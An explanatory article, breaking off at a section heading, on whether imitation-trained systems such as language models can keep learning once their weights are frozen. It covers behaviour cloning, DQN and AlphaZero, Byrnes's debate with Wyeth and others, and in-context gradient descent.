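# Imitation learning and continual learning: can a system trained to copy demonstrations keep acquiring new skills?

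## What imitation learning and continual learning are

Imitation learning trains a machine to copy a demonstrator, which may be a person or another program. The machine trains on a record of the demonstrator performing a task until it outputs what the demonstrator did in the same situation. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and robot control, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, count text generation among its uses. Continual learning is a system's ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills throughout its use without losing those it already has. People do this for decades, but most AI systems now in use do it poorly or not at all.

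Both subjects bear on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models get most of their knowledge by predicting text that people wrote, which is a form of imitation. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this training can copy what a person can already do, but not how the person learns over months and years.

### Weights, activations and the context window

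A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions that turns input numbers into output numbers. The weights are the stored numbers that the network multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. Training means changing the weights a little at a time so that the outputs do better on some measure. Activations are the values the network computes while turning a particular input into an output. They differ for every input and disappear when the computation ends.

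The context window is the text a model can read at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers extended the window to a million tokens, enough for several novels, in the last phase of pretraining. The model writes one token at a time and adds each one to the window, so its earlier output becomes part of its next input.

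When a company releases a model, it normally stops changing the weights. The weights are then "frozen", meaning that every request from every user runs through the same stored numbers and only the activations differ. The blog essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that if a user explains something to a chat model and then opens a new conversation on the same topic, the model retains nothing of the explanation unless the software saved some notes.

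Saved notes matter enough that they need a place in the definitions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models through sequences of professional assignments, treats a learner as a pair: its weights θ and whatever state s the surrounding software keeps outside the weights, such as memory files or written-up procedures. Experience e changes the pair through an update rule U:

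$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

With frozen weights, the rule leaves θ unchanged, so all learning has to be stored in s. The notes then enter the model's context window as text. In the benchmark's main test, all the frontier models had frozen weights and were allowed to keep notes.

### Copying a demonstrator

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It takes a fixed set of recorded situations and actions and trains the network to predict the action from the situation, as one would train a network to predict the label of a photograph. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on ordering problems such as job scheduling, writes the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) in its standard form:

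$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here *s* is a situation (not the stored notes, as in the previous formula), *a* is what the demonstrator did in it, and *D* is the set of recordings. π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to that action. The loss is the average, over the recordings, of the negative log probability of the demonstrator's action. A recording's loss is about 0.1 if the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. In the scheduling paper, the demonstrator is a search program, and the network learns to place jobs in the order the program would have chosen.

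Now let the situation be the text so far, let the action be the next token, and let the demonstrator be whoever wrote the text. The formula becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_{<t},\,x_t)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big]$$

which is the loss for next-word prediction. Nothing has changed except the letters. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) makes the identification in the other direction and calls behaviour cloning with this loss an instance of next-token prediction. The fit is a bit loose in one place. A writer's reading, discarded drafts and second thoughts seldom reach the page, so the record holds the action but only part of the situation that produced it.

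The loss measures only how closely the network agrees with the demonstrator. If a demonstrator makes a certain mistake one time in five, the network reaches its lowest loss by making it equally often. Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" is arbitrary and isn't assumed to perform well.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system on its own attempts. The result of each attempt gets a numerical score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

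An invented example shows the difference. A delivery robot can leave its depot by a left route that takes 10 minutes, a middle route that takes 8, or a right route that takes 5. A human driver has recorded 100 trips, 80 by the left route and 20 by the middle, and has never tried the right.

Behaviour cloning on these records reaches its lowest loss, 0.50, when the robot goes left with probability 0.8 and takes the middle with probability 0.2. Its trips then average 9.6 minutes, the same as the driver's. If a change to the weights moved half of the probability to the right-hand route, the trips would get faster, but the loss would rise to 1.19 and further training would undo the change.

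An RL robot has no records, so it starts by picking routes at random. After each trip it receives a reward, such as minus the number of minutes, and choices that bring more reward than average become more probable. After enough trips the robot goes right nearly every time and averages close to 5 minutes, which is better than anyone ever showed it. But it makes a lot of slow trips early on, it depends on somebody having written down a sensible reward, and it learns nothing about a route it never tries. Foster and colleagues give these drawbacks as the usual reasons for preferring imitation, since for a task like robotic grasping it can be much easier to show the behaviour than to write a reward that produces it.

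### Two systems that had nobody to copy

Two reinforcement learning systems often come up in arguments about continual learning because both started with random weights and learned to play well without any examples of good play.

The first is the deep Q-network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network's input is the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each available joystick action, it outputs a number called a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward if the player takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count somewhat less towards this total.

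Play and learning go on together. At each step the system takes the action with the highest Q-value or, some of the time, a random one. Every action was random at the start, and the random share fell to one in ten over the first million frames. The system stores what happened in a memory of the latest million frames. It then draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the weights to shrink

$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

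where *r* is the reward that followed action *a*, *s′* is the situation that came next, and γ is the discount on later reward. In words, the estimate made before the action should agree with the reward that then arrived plus the discounted estimate made one step later. When the two disagree, the weights move. Points scored late in a sequence of moves gradually raise the estimates for the earlier moves that led there.

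After 10 million frames, the network averaged 168 points at Breakout, where random play scored 1.2 and a human expert scored 31 after about two hours of practice. It beat the expert at three of the seven games but lost badly at some others. At Seaquest, it scored 1,705 points against the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attribute such losses to the need for strategies that extend over a long time. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the design and training procedure stayed the same from game to game, but a network trained for one game could not play another well.

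AlphaZero, the second system, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network for each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and random starting weights. For any board position the network outputs a probability for each legal move, **p**, and a guess *v* at the final result. Training then runs in a loop:

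1. The system plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which plays out many continuations in simulation and uses **p** and *v* to decide which ones deserve attention. The search produces its own set of move probabilities, **π**, and the system picks its move from those.
2. When the game ends, the rules give the outcome *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
3. The weights change so as to reduce the loss below, and the updated network plays the next games.

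$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the guess *v* towards the real outcome, and the last one merely keeps the weights small. The middle term is the behaviour cloning loss again, with the search as the demonstrator. So there is imitation inside AlphaZero, but what the network imitates is its own play after extra thinking time. Search tends to find better moves than the network's first guess, copying those moves improves the first guess, and a better first guess makes the next search stronger. (Iterated amplification and distillation, a plan for building strong AI in rounds of strengthening and copying, has the same shape.)

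In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours and 300,000 training steps. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. During self-play, it also discovered on its own the twelve openings that human players use most.

If training stops at any moment, either system is left with a set of fixed weights that plays at a certain level. The learning process is what changes the weights, and in both systems it consists of an explicit rule that programmers wrote and that ran for hundreds of thousands of steps or more. A recording of the finished AlphaZero's games would show a great deal about how the system plays with its final weights, but it is much less obvious whether recordings of any kind can pass on the learning process.

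### Three meanings of "acquiring new skills"

Researchers do not agree on what continual learning covers. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, criticise their field for mostly studying one narrow task, in which a network learns to recognise new categories batch by batch and must avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities under new training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning more broadly, as growing competence in a changing world, and counts a revised prompt or an external memory as an update just as much as a change to the weights. A chatbot that keeps good notes is a continual learner under this definition, but may not be one to someone thinking of AlphaZero, which improved by updating its network's weights.

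It helps to separate three things that could happen when a new programming language appears after a model's training has ended.

The developers could collect programs that experts have written in the language and train the model on them. The model would gain a skill, and the developers could repeat the process for as long as there are experts. But someone else has to have the skill first, and the developers have to train it into the model.

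A user could instead paste the manual into the context window, and the model may then write passable programs. This is in-context learning, which *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) defines as adapting to a new task at the time of use, from demonstrations in the prompt, without updating any parameters. The improvement lasts as long as the manual stays in the window or software keeps putting it back.

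If there were no manual and no experts, the model would have to run experiments, notice what works, form its own ideas of how the language behaves, and build further ideas on those, for months if necessary. This is open-ended continual learning, in which a learner keeps building new concepts on ones it formed earlier, without limit and without examples to copy. The deep Q-network and AlphaZero did something like this within a single game, and humans did it when they invented mathematics.

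Byrnes and his critics disagree about how far a model with frozen weights can get at open-ended learning, where it must work things out over a long period with nobody to copy. Such a model can improve only through in-context learning, using its activations, the text in its context window and any notes it can reread. Nobody doubts that retraining on new demonstrations works, or that models can use a manual.

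### Where imitation sits in current models

Imitation is only part of how developers train a frontier model. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, describes the usual order. Developers first pretrain the model on raw text, then use supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers. Both of these stages are imitation. Next, they train the model on preferences, most commonly using RL with a reward model that learned from human comparisons of answers. In a related method, RL from verifiable rewards, a program provides the score, for instance by testing whether the model's code runs correctly. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook, that supervised fine-tuning teaches form and RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgment.

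Developers use the same vocabulary. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, refers to their "initial imitation learning stages", and the training it describes ends with RL on verifiable rewards alone. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) measured its models after every stage and found that RL accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning and instruction following. RL added 5.6 points for the smaller model and 7.3 for the larger one on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 5.1 and 11.4 on the benchmark ACPBench. RL started from networks already trained by imitation, so these gains don't show what it would have achieved from random weights.

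Because of this mixture, when a current model does something no person ever demonstrated, the cause may be RL rather than imitation. But RL normally stops before release, like the rest of training, so the model people use is no longer being updated by a rule like AlphaZero's. The question is whether training a network to copy what demonstrators do can also enable it to keep learning as they did, once its weights are frozen and there is nobody left to copy.

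## The argument that imitation cannot reproduce a learning process

In a 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that copying a learner cannot give a network the ability to learn. The essay continues a dispute from the year before with the researcher Cole Wyeth. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence.

### A frozen copy of a learner

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, the deep Q-network starts from random weights and learns Breakout over a million steps. A second network then trains on the recording. This network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and it learns to predict each next move as a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play, and it always makes the move it considers most probable.

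Byrnes accepts that such a copy may well reproduce the play in the recording. But to imitate the learning well, it would have to keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it played in ways far better than, and different from, anything in the recording. He thinks it would not improve like this, even with a context window large enough to hold all ten million moves.

1. The deep Q-network improves because an update rule changes its weights, and the changes build on one another over millions of steps.
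2. The copy's weights no longer change, so anything it learns during play has to sit in its activations or in the contents of its context window.
3. Training can only pick out something that a transformer of the given size is able to compute. With unlimited data it arrives at the closest match to the deep Q-network, which need not be a close one.
4. No transformer of practical size can compute what a different large learning algorithm, with its own network and its own update rule, would arrive at after millions of updates.
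5. The only practical way to find out what that algorithm would arrive at is to run it. But a system that runs it is learning by that algorithm's rule, and Byrnes no longer calls this imitation learning.

Two learning algorithms are involved here, and Byrnes thinks people often confuse them. One is the gradient descent that trains the transformer to predict moves, and it stops when the developers freeze the weights. The other is the deep Q-network's update rule, which the transformer never ran because it trained only on the rule's results.

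Participants in the debate disagree about whether a practical transformer could compute the result of so much learning, and about whether running a learning algorithm rules out having acquired it by imitation. None of them disputes the description of the set-up.

### An imitator with unlimited computing power

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator would pass his test. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that considers every program a computer could run. Each program *p* starts with a weight that depends on its length ℓ(*p*) in bits:

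$$w(p) = 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

An ideal imitator could consider every possible program, giving each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then favours the programs that fit the data and predicts by a weighted vote. A deep Q-network learning Breakout is itself a program, update rule included, so it is among those considered, and with enough recorded play the vote comes to agree with it. To predict the network's next ten million moves, the imitator in effect keeps running that program, so it improves as the network does. No real machine can do this because there are infinitely many programs, but the example shows that the goal of matching a demonstrator doesn't itself prevent an imitator from continuing to learn.

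A transformer can represent far fewer functions, only those that a forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers) can compute under some setting of the weights. If none of them carries out Q-learning over a long history, more training data will not produce one that does.

Byrnes adds that ten thousand forward passes with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, would change nothing. This is too strong as a claim about what a transformer can compute. *Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent*, by Chen, Ganti and colleagues, shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any number of gradient descent steps, on a network of any size, if it writes out the intermediate steps. Without them, simulating more updates or a bigger network would take a deeper or wider transformer.

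Byrnes can accept the result of Chen and colleagues. He says that a language model can do anything in its context window in a trivial sense, because it could emulate a general-purpose computer symbol by symbol without understanding what the computer was doing, but he doesn't find this realistic. The result is about what a transformer could do with suitable weights. Training on Breakout moves might not find those weights, because the recording contains the moves but none of the arithmetic that changed the deep Q-network's weights between them. The transformer therefore has no example of the calculations it would need to write out.

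Cost is the other obstacle Byrnes raises. To find the right learning algorithm by trial, training would in effect have to run a huge number of large learning algorithms side by side, when running even one is expensive. By his estimate, the more ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms in the research literature choose among possibilities that about 100 bits can specify. The source code of a real learning system contains far more information than that. (A one-megabyte file is eight million bits.)

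The argument shows how hard it would be to reproduce the deep Q-network's learning update by update, but an imitator would only have to keep improving by some means. A commenter on the essay argued that an approximation would be enough, and that a much larger network might achieve one when copying a small network. People learn Breakout without performing millions of Q-learning updates, and the human expert in the Atari experiments had about two hours of practice. A language model also starts a new task with a great deal of knowledge, and it might manage with a way of learning that takes less computation than the one in its training data.

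Another commenter worried that the argument proves too much. Ten years ago, someone could have used it to show that no transformer would ever do programming tasks that take an expert eight hours, since those tasks involve some learning, such as finding one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a model doesn't need to learn anything new for such tasks. He imagines a person who has spent a century reading code day and night, two billion lines in all, and can do the work by recombining familiar pieces. He may well be right, but his claim is then hard to test on ordinary work, because he can attribute any success to prior knowledge. A fair test needs material that could not have been in the model's training data.

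### The sealed data centre and the laser manual

Byrnes uses game-playing systems because he thinks people learn in broadly the same way, with the brain running a form of reinforcement learning that also builds a model of the world. Many would dispute that, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that months of study cause lasting changes in the brain.

Byrnes's human example is Joe, a typical person who spends a month learning introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating Joe as he was before the month and as he was after it. He thinks they can't imitate how Joe got from one to the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has invented yet. If a model were trained on the diaries of a thousand people working through the same course, Byrnes expects it would learn category theory and the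 usual beginners' misunderstandings, but not a general method of making sense of an unfamiliar subject.

Byrnes also imagines a larger version, based on the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In this version, the datacenter is sealed for the equivalent of 100 years. Byrnes expects that human geniuses living there in a virtual world would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but that language models with frozen weights would not, however long their context windows. Amodei, as Byrnes reads him, thinks longer windows might be enough.

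The argument depends on how much time the sealed humans have. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, and that future models might match what the humans could do in one minute. A minute is too short for people to form and absorb new concepts, so their ability to keep learning would help them little.

The box in Byrnes's thought experiment contains a virtual world to explore, and he only requires that nobody inside receives the new ideas ready-made. This answers the objection that humans need data too, since babies alone in the box wouldn't learn to speak, and our ancestors invented language and science with a constant stream of information through their eyes and ears. A better objection is that the thought experiment illustrates Byrnes's expectation without supporting it. Someone who expects long context windows to work will imagine a different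 result when the doors open.

A commenter asked why it isn't continual learning when an AI agent writes down a user's favourite colour and looks it up later. In time, such an agent could store the usable knowledge of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes answered with the analogy of Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who is given a database of facts from a thousand textbooks and asked to invent a cheaper solid-state lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Grog looks up a laser safety manual and finds a limit on the energy of a reflected beam, for pulses between one nanosecond and 50 microseconds. He doesn't know what a laser, a beam diameter or a nanosecond is, and nearly every other entry is just as hard for him to understand. He would need years of study before he could use the database, and that study would change his brain.

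The commenter pointed out that language models, unlike Grog, already have a broad base of understanding. Byrnes agreed, but said that this understanding covers only what people have worked out so far. He argued that someone from today who woke up in 2100, with a database about sciences that don't exist today, would be as helpless as Grog.

The analogy works against the favourite-colour database, but less clearly against a long context window, because a model that reads a textbook there could be like Grog owning the book or like Grog studying it. As a transformer reads, it stores activations for the earlier pages and can use them when it processes later ones. Another commenter noticed a large difference in Claude when it read book-length texts from start to finish, which seemed like learning the material, rather than merely having them available, which seemed like owning a book without having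 read it. Byrnes doubts that stored activations can carry an understanding of many new ideas that depend on each other, and he defends this with a further thought experiment about linear algebra. Whether they can is a factual question that the story of Grog can't settle.

### From Elo 2500 to Elo 3500

The chess version of the argument dates from the 2025 exchange between Wyeth and Byrnes. Wyeth had proposed a safety plan that relies on AI systems imitating people, and Byrnes objected that the copies would lack people's ability to learn. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too.

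A sufficiently good imitation of a human learner would also learn, almost by definition, but it is difficult to make the imitation good enough. Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero in place of the human. AlphaZero learns, so a sufficiently good imitation of it should learn too. To do so, a general-purpose network would have to learn from examples the whole cycle of self-play, search and weight updates, repeated by his count fifty million times. A network of astronomical size might manage this in principle. In practice, Byrnes said, the way to get something that learns like AlphaZero is to build AlphaZero or something very similar, which he would call reverse engineering.

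Wyeth thought this badly mistaken. Training a network to copy AlphaZero is easy, he said, and AlphaZero needs its complicated machinery only to get started from nothing. Byrnes agreed about copying a finished player and proposed a sharper test of the rest:

- Train AlphaZero at chess from scratch until it reaches Elo 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and stop.
- Train a transformer on data from every stage of that climb, using the snapshots of AlphaZero in any way that helps.
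- Run the transformer by itself, with no weight updates and no self-play, and see whether it can extend the climb to Elo 3500.

Elo ratings turn differences in strength into expected results. A player rated Δ points below an opponent expects to win a share of the points equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

For a gap of 1,000 points, this comes to 0.3%, or about one win in 317 games. So the transformer would have to become good enough to beat every player in its training data nearly every time.

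Wyeth first answered that the claim is "certainly false". He added that someone will have to solve efficient continual learning before language models reach human-level general intelligence, and that the solution would probably work for imitation learners too. Byrnes replied that between 1900 and 2025, people went from knowing nothing about designing nanotechnology to partly understanding it. He asked why, if a future imitator could continue that scientific progress, as Wyeth believed, it couldn't also continue AlphaZero's progress in chess.

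In response, Wyeth changed his answer. He said he hadn't realised that the question covered future imitation learning systems, and that "in that case, yes, it will work". He added that, for a fair comparison, the imitator should have a chess simulator and would have to play about as many games as AlphaZero does, though it wouldn't need to search and then copy the search as AlphaZero does.

Byrnes and Wyeth were answering different questions, so their answers conflict less than they seem to. Byrnes had ruled out self-play and weight updates. In Wyeth's later version, the imitator plays millions of games and must store what it learns from them. If it stores this in its weights, Byrnes's claim about frozen models still stands. The exchange therefore did not show that either of them was wrong about present-day transformers, on which they turned out to agree.

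The chess test also has a loophole that neither of them closed. Chess programs play better when they search further ahead, so a frozen model that had learned to write out a search could play above 2500 by spending longer on each move, without learning anything as it played. To test continual learning, the test would have to measure whether the model plays better in its thousandth game than in its first, given the same time per move.

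### Writing the search out as text

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in the 2025 exchange that Byrnes overrates the difficulty of getting search into a neural network. A tree search is an algorithm, so a language model can write out its steps as a sequence. Gwern sketched how this would work for Go.

A Go board has 361 points, so a model can write down a position and a value estimate for each point in a few hundred tokens. A context window of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 boards, enough for 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model writes out these boards, compares them and rewrites the original board with better estimates. For instance, if the fourth move turned out better than it looked, its value might go up by 0.01. The model then picks a deeper position and repeats the process, and when the game ends, it starts a new game.

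Byrnes replied that he didn't particularly disagree with any of this. He had argued that something has to update the weights as the system runs, not that strong AI needs a separate tree search. Gwern's scheme does update the weights, because the model trains on each improved board as it goes along, which makes it more likely to produce the better estimates next time. The proposal therefore shows how a language model might take over the search that programmers built into AlphaZero, but not how a model could do without weight updates.

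A token count suggests how much depends on those updates. At 722 numbers per board and one token per number, the 196 boards of a single lookahead take about 140,000 tokens. A 200-move game with one lookahead per move would take 28 million. A model with frozen weights and a million-token context window could keep its calculations for about seven moves. It could discard them and keep brief notes, but the notes would have to replace everything AlphaZero stores in its weights. Gwern conceded that the scheme would probably be a lot less efficient than AlphaZero, and left open how to build in the rules of the game.

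### Choosing a learning algorithm by imitation

When Byrnes published his essay, Wyeth replied more fully than before. He agreed that in-context learning without weight updates probably won't be enough, and described himself as one of the most prolific advocates of that view. But he said that holding this view had made his predictions worse overall. He now leans slightly toward betting that small changes, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning.

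Wyeth rejected the last step of the argument, that a system running a real learning algorithm can't be an imitation learner, because the system might have learned by imitation to run that algorithm. Byrnes asked what would be changing the weights in such a system. Wyeth replied that at an outer level, the system trains to match its teacher's outputs, while at an inner level it keeps learning during use, either through real weight updates that it has learned how to make or through very rich activations. He doubted that text in the context window would be enough, though he thought a vast amount of written reasoning might be.

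Byrnes then offered a restatement that Wyeth accepted, in which programmers write a family of continual learning algorithms with adjustable settings and use imitation to find the settings that match the teacher. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle.

A toy case, invented here, shows what each side gets out of it. A teacher is estimating how often a slot machine pays out. Its estimate starts at 0, moves to 0.1 after one win and to 0.19 after a second. The programmers assume a rule of the form

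$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \eta\,(\text{result} - \text{old estimate})$$

in which a win counts as 1, and imitation finds that η = 0.1 fits both steps. The copy can now learn without the teacher. After 50 more wins its estimate stands at 0.996, a value that appears nowhere in the demonstration. Imitation has passed on a learning process, as Wyeth says it can. But it supplied a single number. The programmers supplied the rule, along with a stored estimate that goes on changing during use, and those are the parts Byrnes says a frozen transformer lacks.

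How widely this reply applies depends on the family. Wyeth admits that imitating a person's learning would first require a great continual learning algorithm, so imitation would be refining an ability that somebody had already built. Byrnes set aside the question of whether human learning belongs to any family that programmers could write down. If it does, his claim that imitation can't transmit a learning process is false as a general statement, though it could still hold for current language models.

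### Is the fault in imitation or in transformers?

Several commenters thought that Byrnes had blamed imitation learning for a limitation of the transformer architecture. The number of layers in a transformer limits how many computational steps it can perform in sequence during a forward pass (its serial depth). One commenter pointed out that this limit is the same whether the weights are set by imitation learning, reinforcement learning or any other method. Another suggested the simpler conclusion that transformers can't do continual learning while they run, even after training on records of continual learning.

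On this view, imitation might still work with a different design. A recurrent network updates an internal state at every step, so it can accumulate what it learns there while its weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning algorithms apply the same update rule repeatedly, and a recurrent network might learn that rule from enough examples.

One commenter tried this on a very small scale by training an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The demonstrations lasted 50 steps, and the commenter reported that the trained copy went on learning successfully up to step 100. This counts against the broadest reading of Byrnes's claim, because imitation passed on a learning process that continued beyond the length of the examples. It is weak evidence against the claim he cares about, because the strategy only requires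 keeping a running count and an average for each machine, not building one idea on another.

Byrnes also conceded that imitation could reproduce a learning process in principle. A recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could imitate the billion weights of another learning algorithm, and each step of the network could imitate a weight update. He strongly believes that training would never find such a solution in practice, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the original algorithm, though he didn't calculate how much. By "can't", then, he means hopelessly impractical, and whether that is true depends on engineering facts that can change.

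### The five claims

One commenter asked whether the essay was about models trained only on next-word prediction or about the models people use, which have also been trained with reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted that he had been a bit sloppy in jumping between different beliefs, and he separated out five, which need different kinds of evidence.

Byrnes tentatively claims that language models get their abilities mainly from imitation, but leaves "mainly" undefined. The relevant evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and from research on where progress has come from. Byrnes cites work that credits most algorithmic progress to better data. But the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) quotes, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the major new training stage of 2025 and credited it with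 problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning to humans. The claim becomes weaker as developers do more of this training, but Byrnes's view of what imitation can teach doesn't depend on this claim.

**Imitation cannot teach a model to learn continually.** The direct test uses algorithm distillation, which trains a model on a record of another learner's progress. Byrnes proposed ending the record well before the teacher reaches its best play, then checking whether the student's score keeps rising past anything in the data. Improving faster than the teacher did isn't enough. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to find an enemy's weak point in a video game can then beat that enemy in five minutes, having learned only where the weak point is.

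**A broader claim is that no form of meta-learning can teach a model to keep learning either.** Meta-learning here means training, including reinforcement learning, that aims to make a model a better learner in use. Byrnes says his argument really implies this broader claim, which fits the complaint that the argument is about frozen transformers. Relevant evidence includes mathematical results on what a fixed network can compute and experiments in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for improving during a long task. One commenter expects longer tasks to put increasing pressure on models to learn as they go. If such training taught models to keep learning, it would refute the broader claim but leave open whether imitation alone could do the same.

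Byrnes claims that a model can use concepts fluently only if they are in its weights. As evidence, he points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models do worse in odd private codebases full of details that appear nowhere on the internet. Both facts would also fit if models could learn a fair amount from context, but less well than from training. A cleaner experiment would keep a whole field out of a model's training data, then supply the field's textbooks in the context window and set problems that go beyond them. If the model solved those problems, that would weaken both his claim and his prediction about the sealed data centre, which rests on it.

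**A closed system of language models cannot come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights.** Byrnes treats this as a separate subject because a model that keeps retraining on its own output would be a real continual learner by his definition, though he doubts how well it would work. He argues that something has to decide which new ideas to keep, and that errors will compound if the only test is the model's own judgment. When a commenter brought up a new system that had done well at mathematics, Byrnes ended his side of the argument with "Time will tell!" He also noted that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

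Testing this argument requires long runs of self-training without fresh human data, and those tests should track what checks the model's work. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) instead studies models that edit their own weights directly, and includes a test in which a model repairs a damaged copy of itself. The repair restores abilities that the model had before the damage. To count against Byrnes's argument, a model's edits would have to store an idea that nobody had taught it, and later edits would have to build on that idea.

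## Theory: how much learning fits in a network with fixed weights

Byrnes grants that a frozen model can imitate a small number of weight updates in its activations. Theorists have worked out how a transformer could do this for simple problems, and have proved limits on what it can compute in one forward pass. These results help show how many updates a frozen model can imitate.

### A step of gradient descent in one attention layer

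Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the context window. At each position, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer compares that position's query with the keys at other positions and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. Standard transformers use a function called softmax to turn the match scores into weights that add up to one. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simplified version without softmax, which weights each value by the dot product of its key and the query.

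Their task is linear regression. The context holds *N* examples, each an input *x* with its correct output *y*, and the model has to predict *y* for a new input. A linear model predicts *Wx*, and its loss on the examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Gradient descent moves *W* in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η. Starting from *W* = 0, one step gives

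$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^{\top}$$

Now let an attention layer use *x* as both key and query, and −*y* as the value, with η/*N* as a fixed multiplier. The layer then changes the *y* entry at every position *j* like this:

$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

The *y* entry for the new input starts at 0. The layer changes it to minus the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent, so reversing the sign gives the prediction. For each example, the layer replaces *y* with the model's remaining error, which is *y* minus the prediction. A further layer with the same weights can then reduce these errors, which amounts to another step of gradient descent.

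Here is an example with two steps worked by hand. The examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the right rule is to multiply by 3, and the new input is 4. With η = 0.2 and *N* = 2, the multiplier is 0.1. Both sums below include only the examples, not the new input. In the first layer, the sum is 3 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 15, so the layer subtracts 1.5*x* from each *y* entry, which leaves 1.5 and 3 for the examples. In the second, the sum is 1.5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7.5, so the layer subtracts 0.75*x*.

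| Position | *x* | *y* at the start | *y* after one layer | *y* after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Example | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| New input | 4 | 0 | −6 | −9 |

The prediction is 6 after the first layer and 9 after the second, and the correct answer is 12. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same predictions, because its weight goes from 0 to 1.5 to 2.25, and 1.5 × 4 = 6 and 2.25 × 4 = 9. Each further layer would halve the remaining error, so ten layers would give 11.99. The learned weight exists in the network only through its effect on the *y* entries, which are activations.

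Training can find this solution. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random regression problems, its weights matched the construction up to a rescaling. The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent on inputs larger than any in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, among single layers of this kind trained on similar data, one that takes a single gradient step achieves the lowest possible training loss.

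All this covers only a small part of learning. A network that also has a transformer's ordinary feed-forward layers can fit curves such as sine waves, but it does this by adjusting a linear model on top of features that stay fixed during use. The deep Q-network's updates changed its features as well. Some layers may also be needed for other tasks. When each *x* and *y* arrived as separate tokens, which is closer to how text arrives, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because its first layer was used to pair each *x* with its *y*.

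### Why a longer context does not add steps

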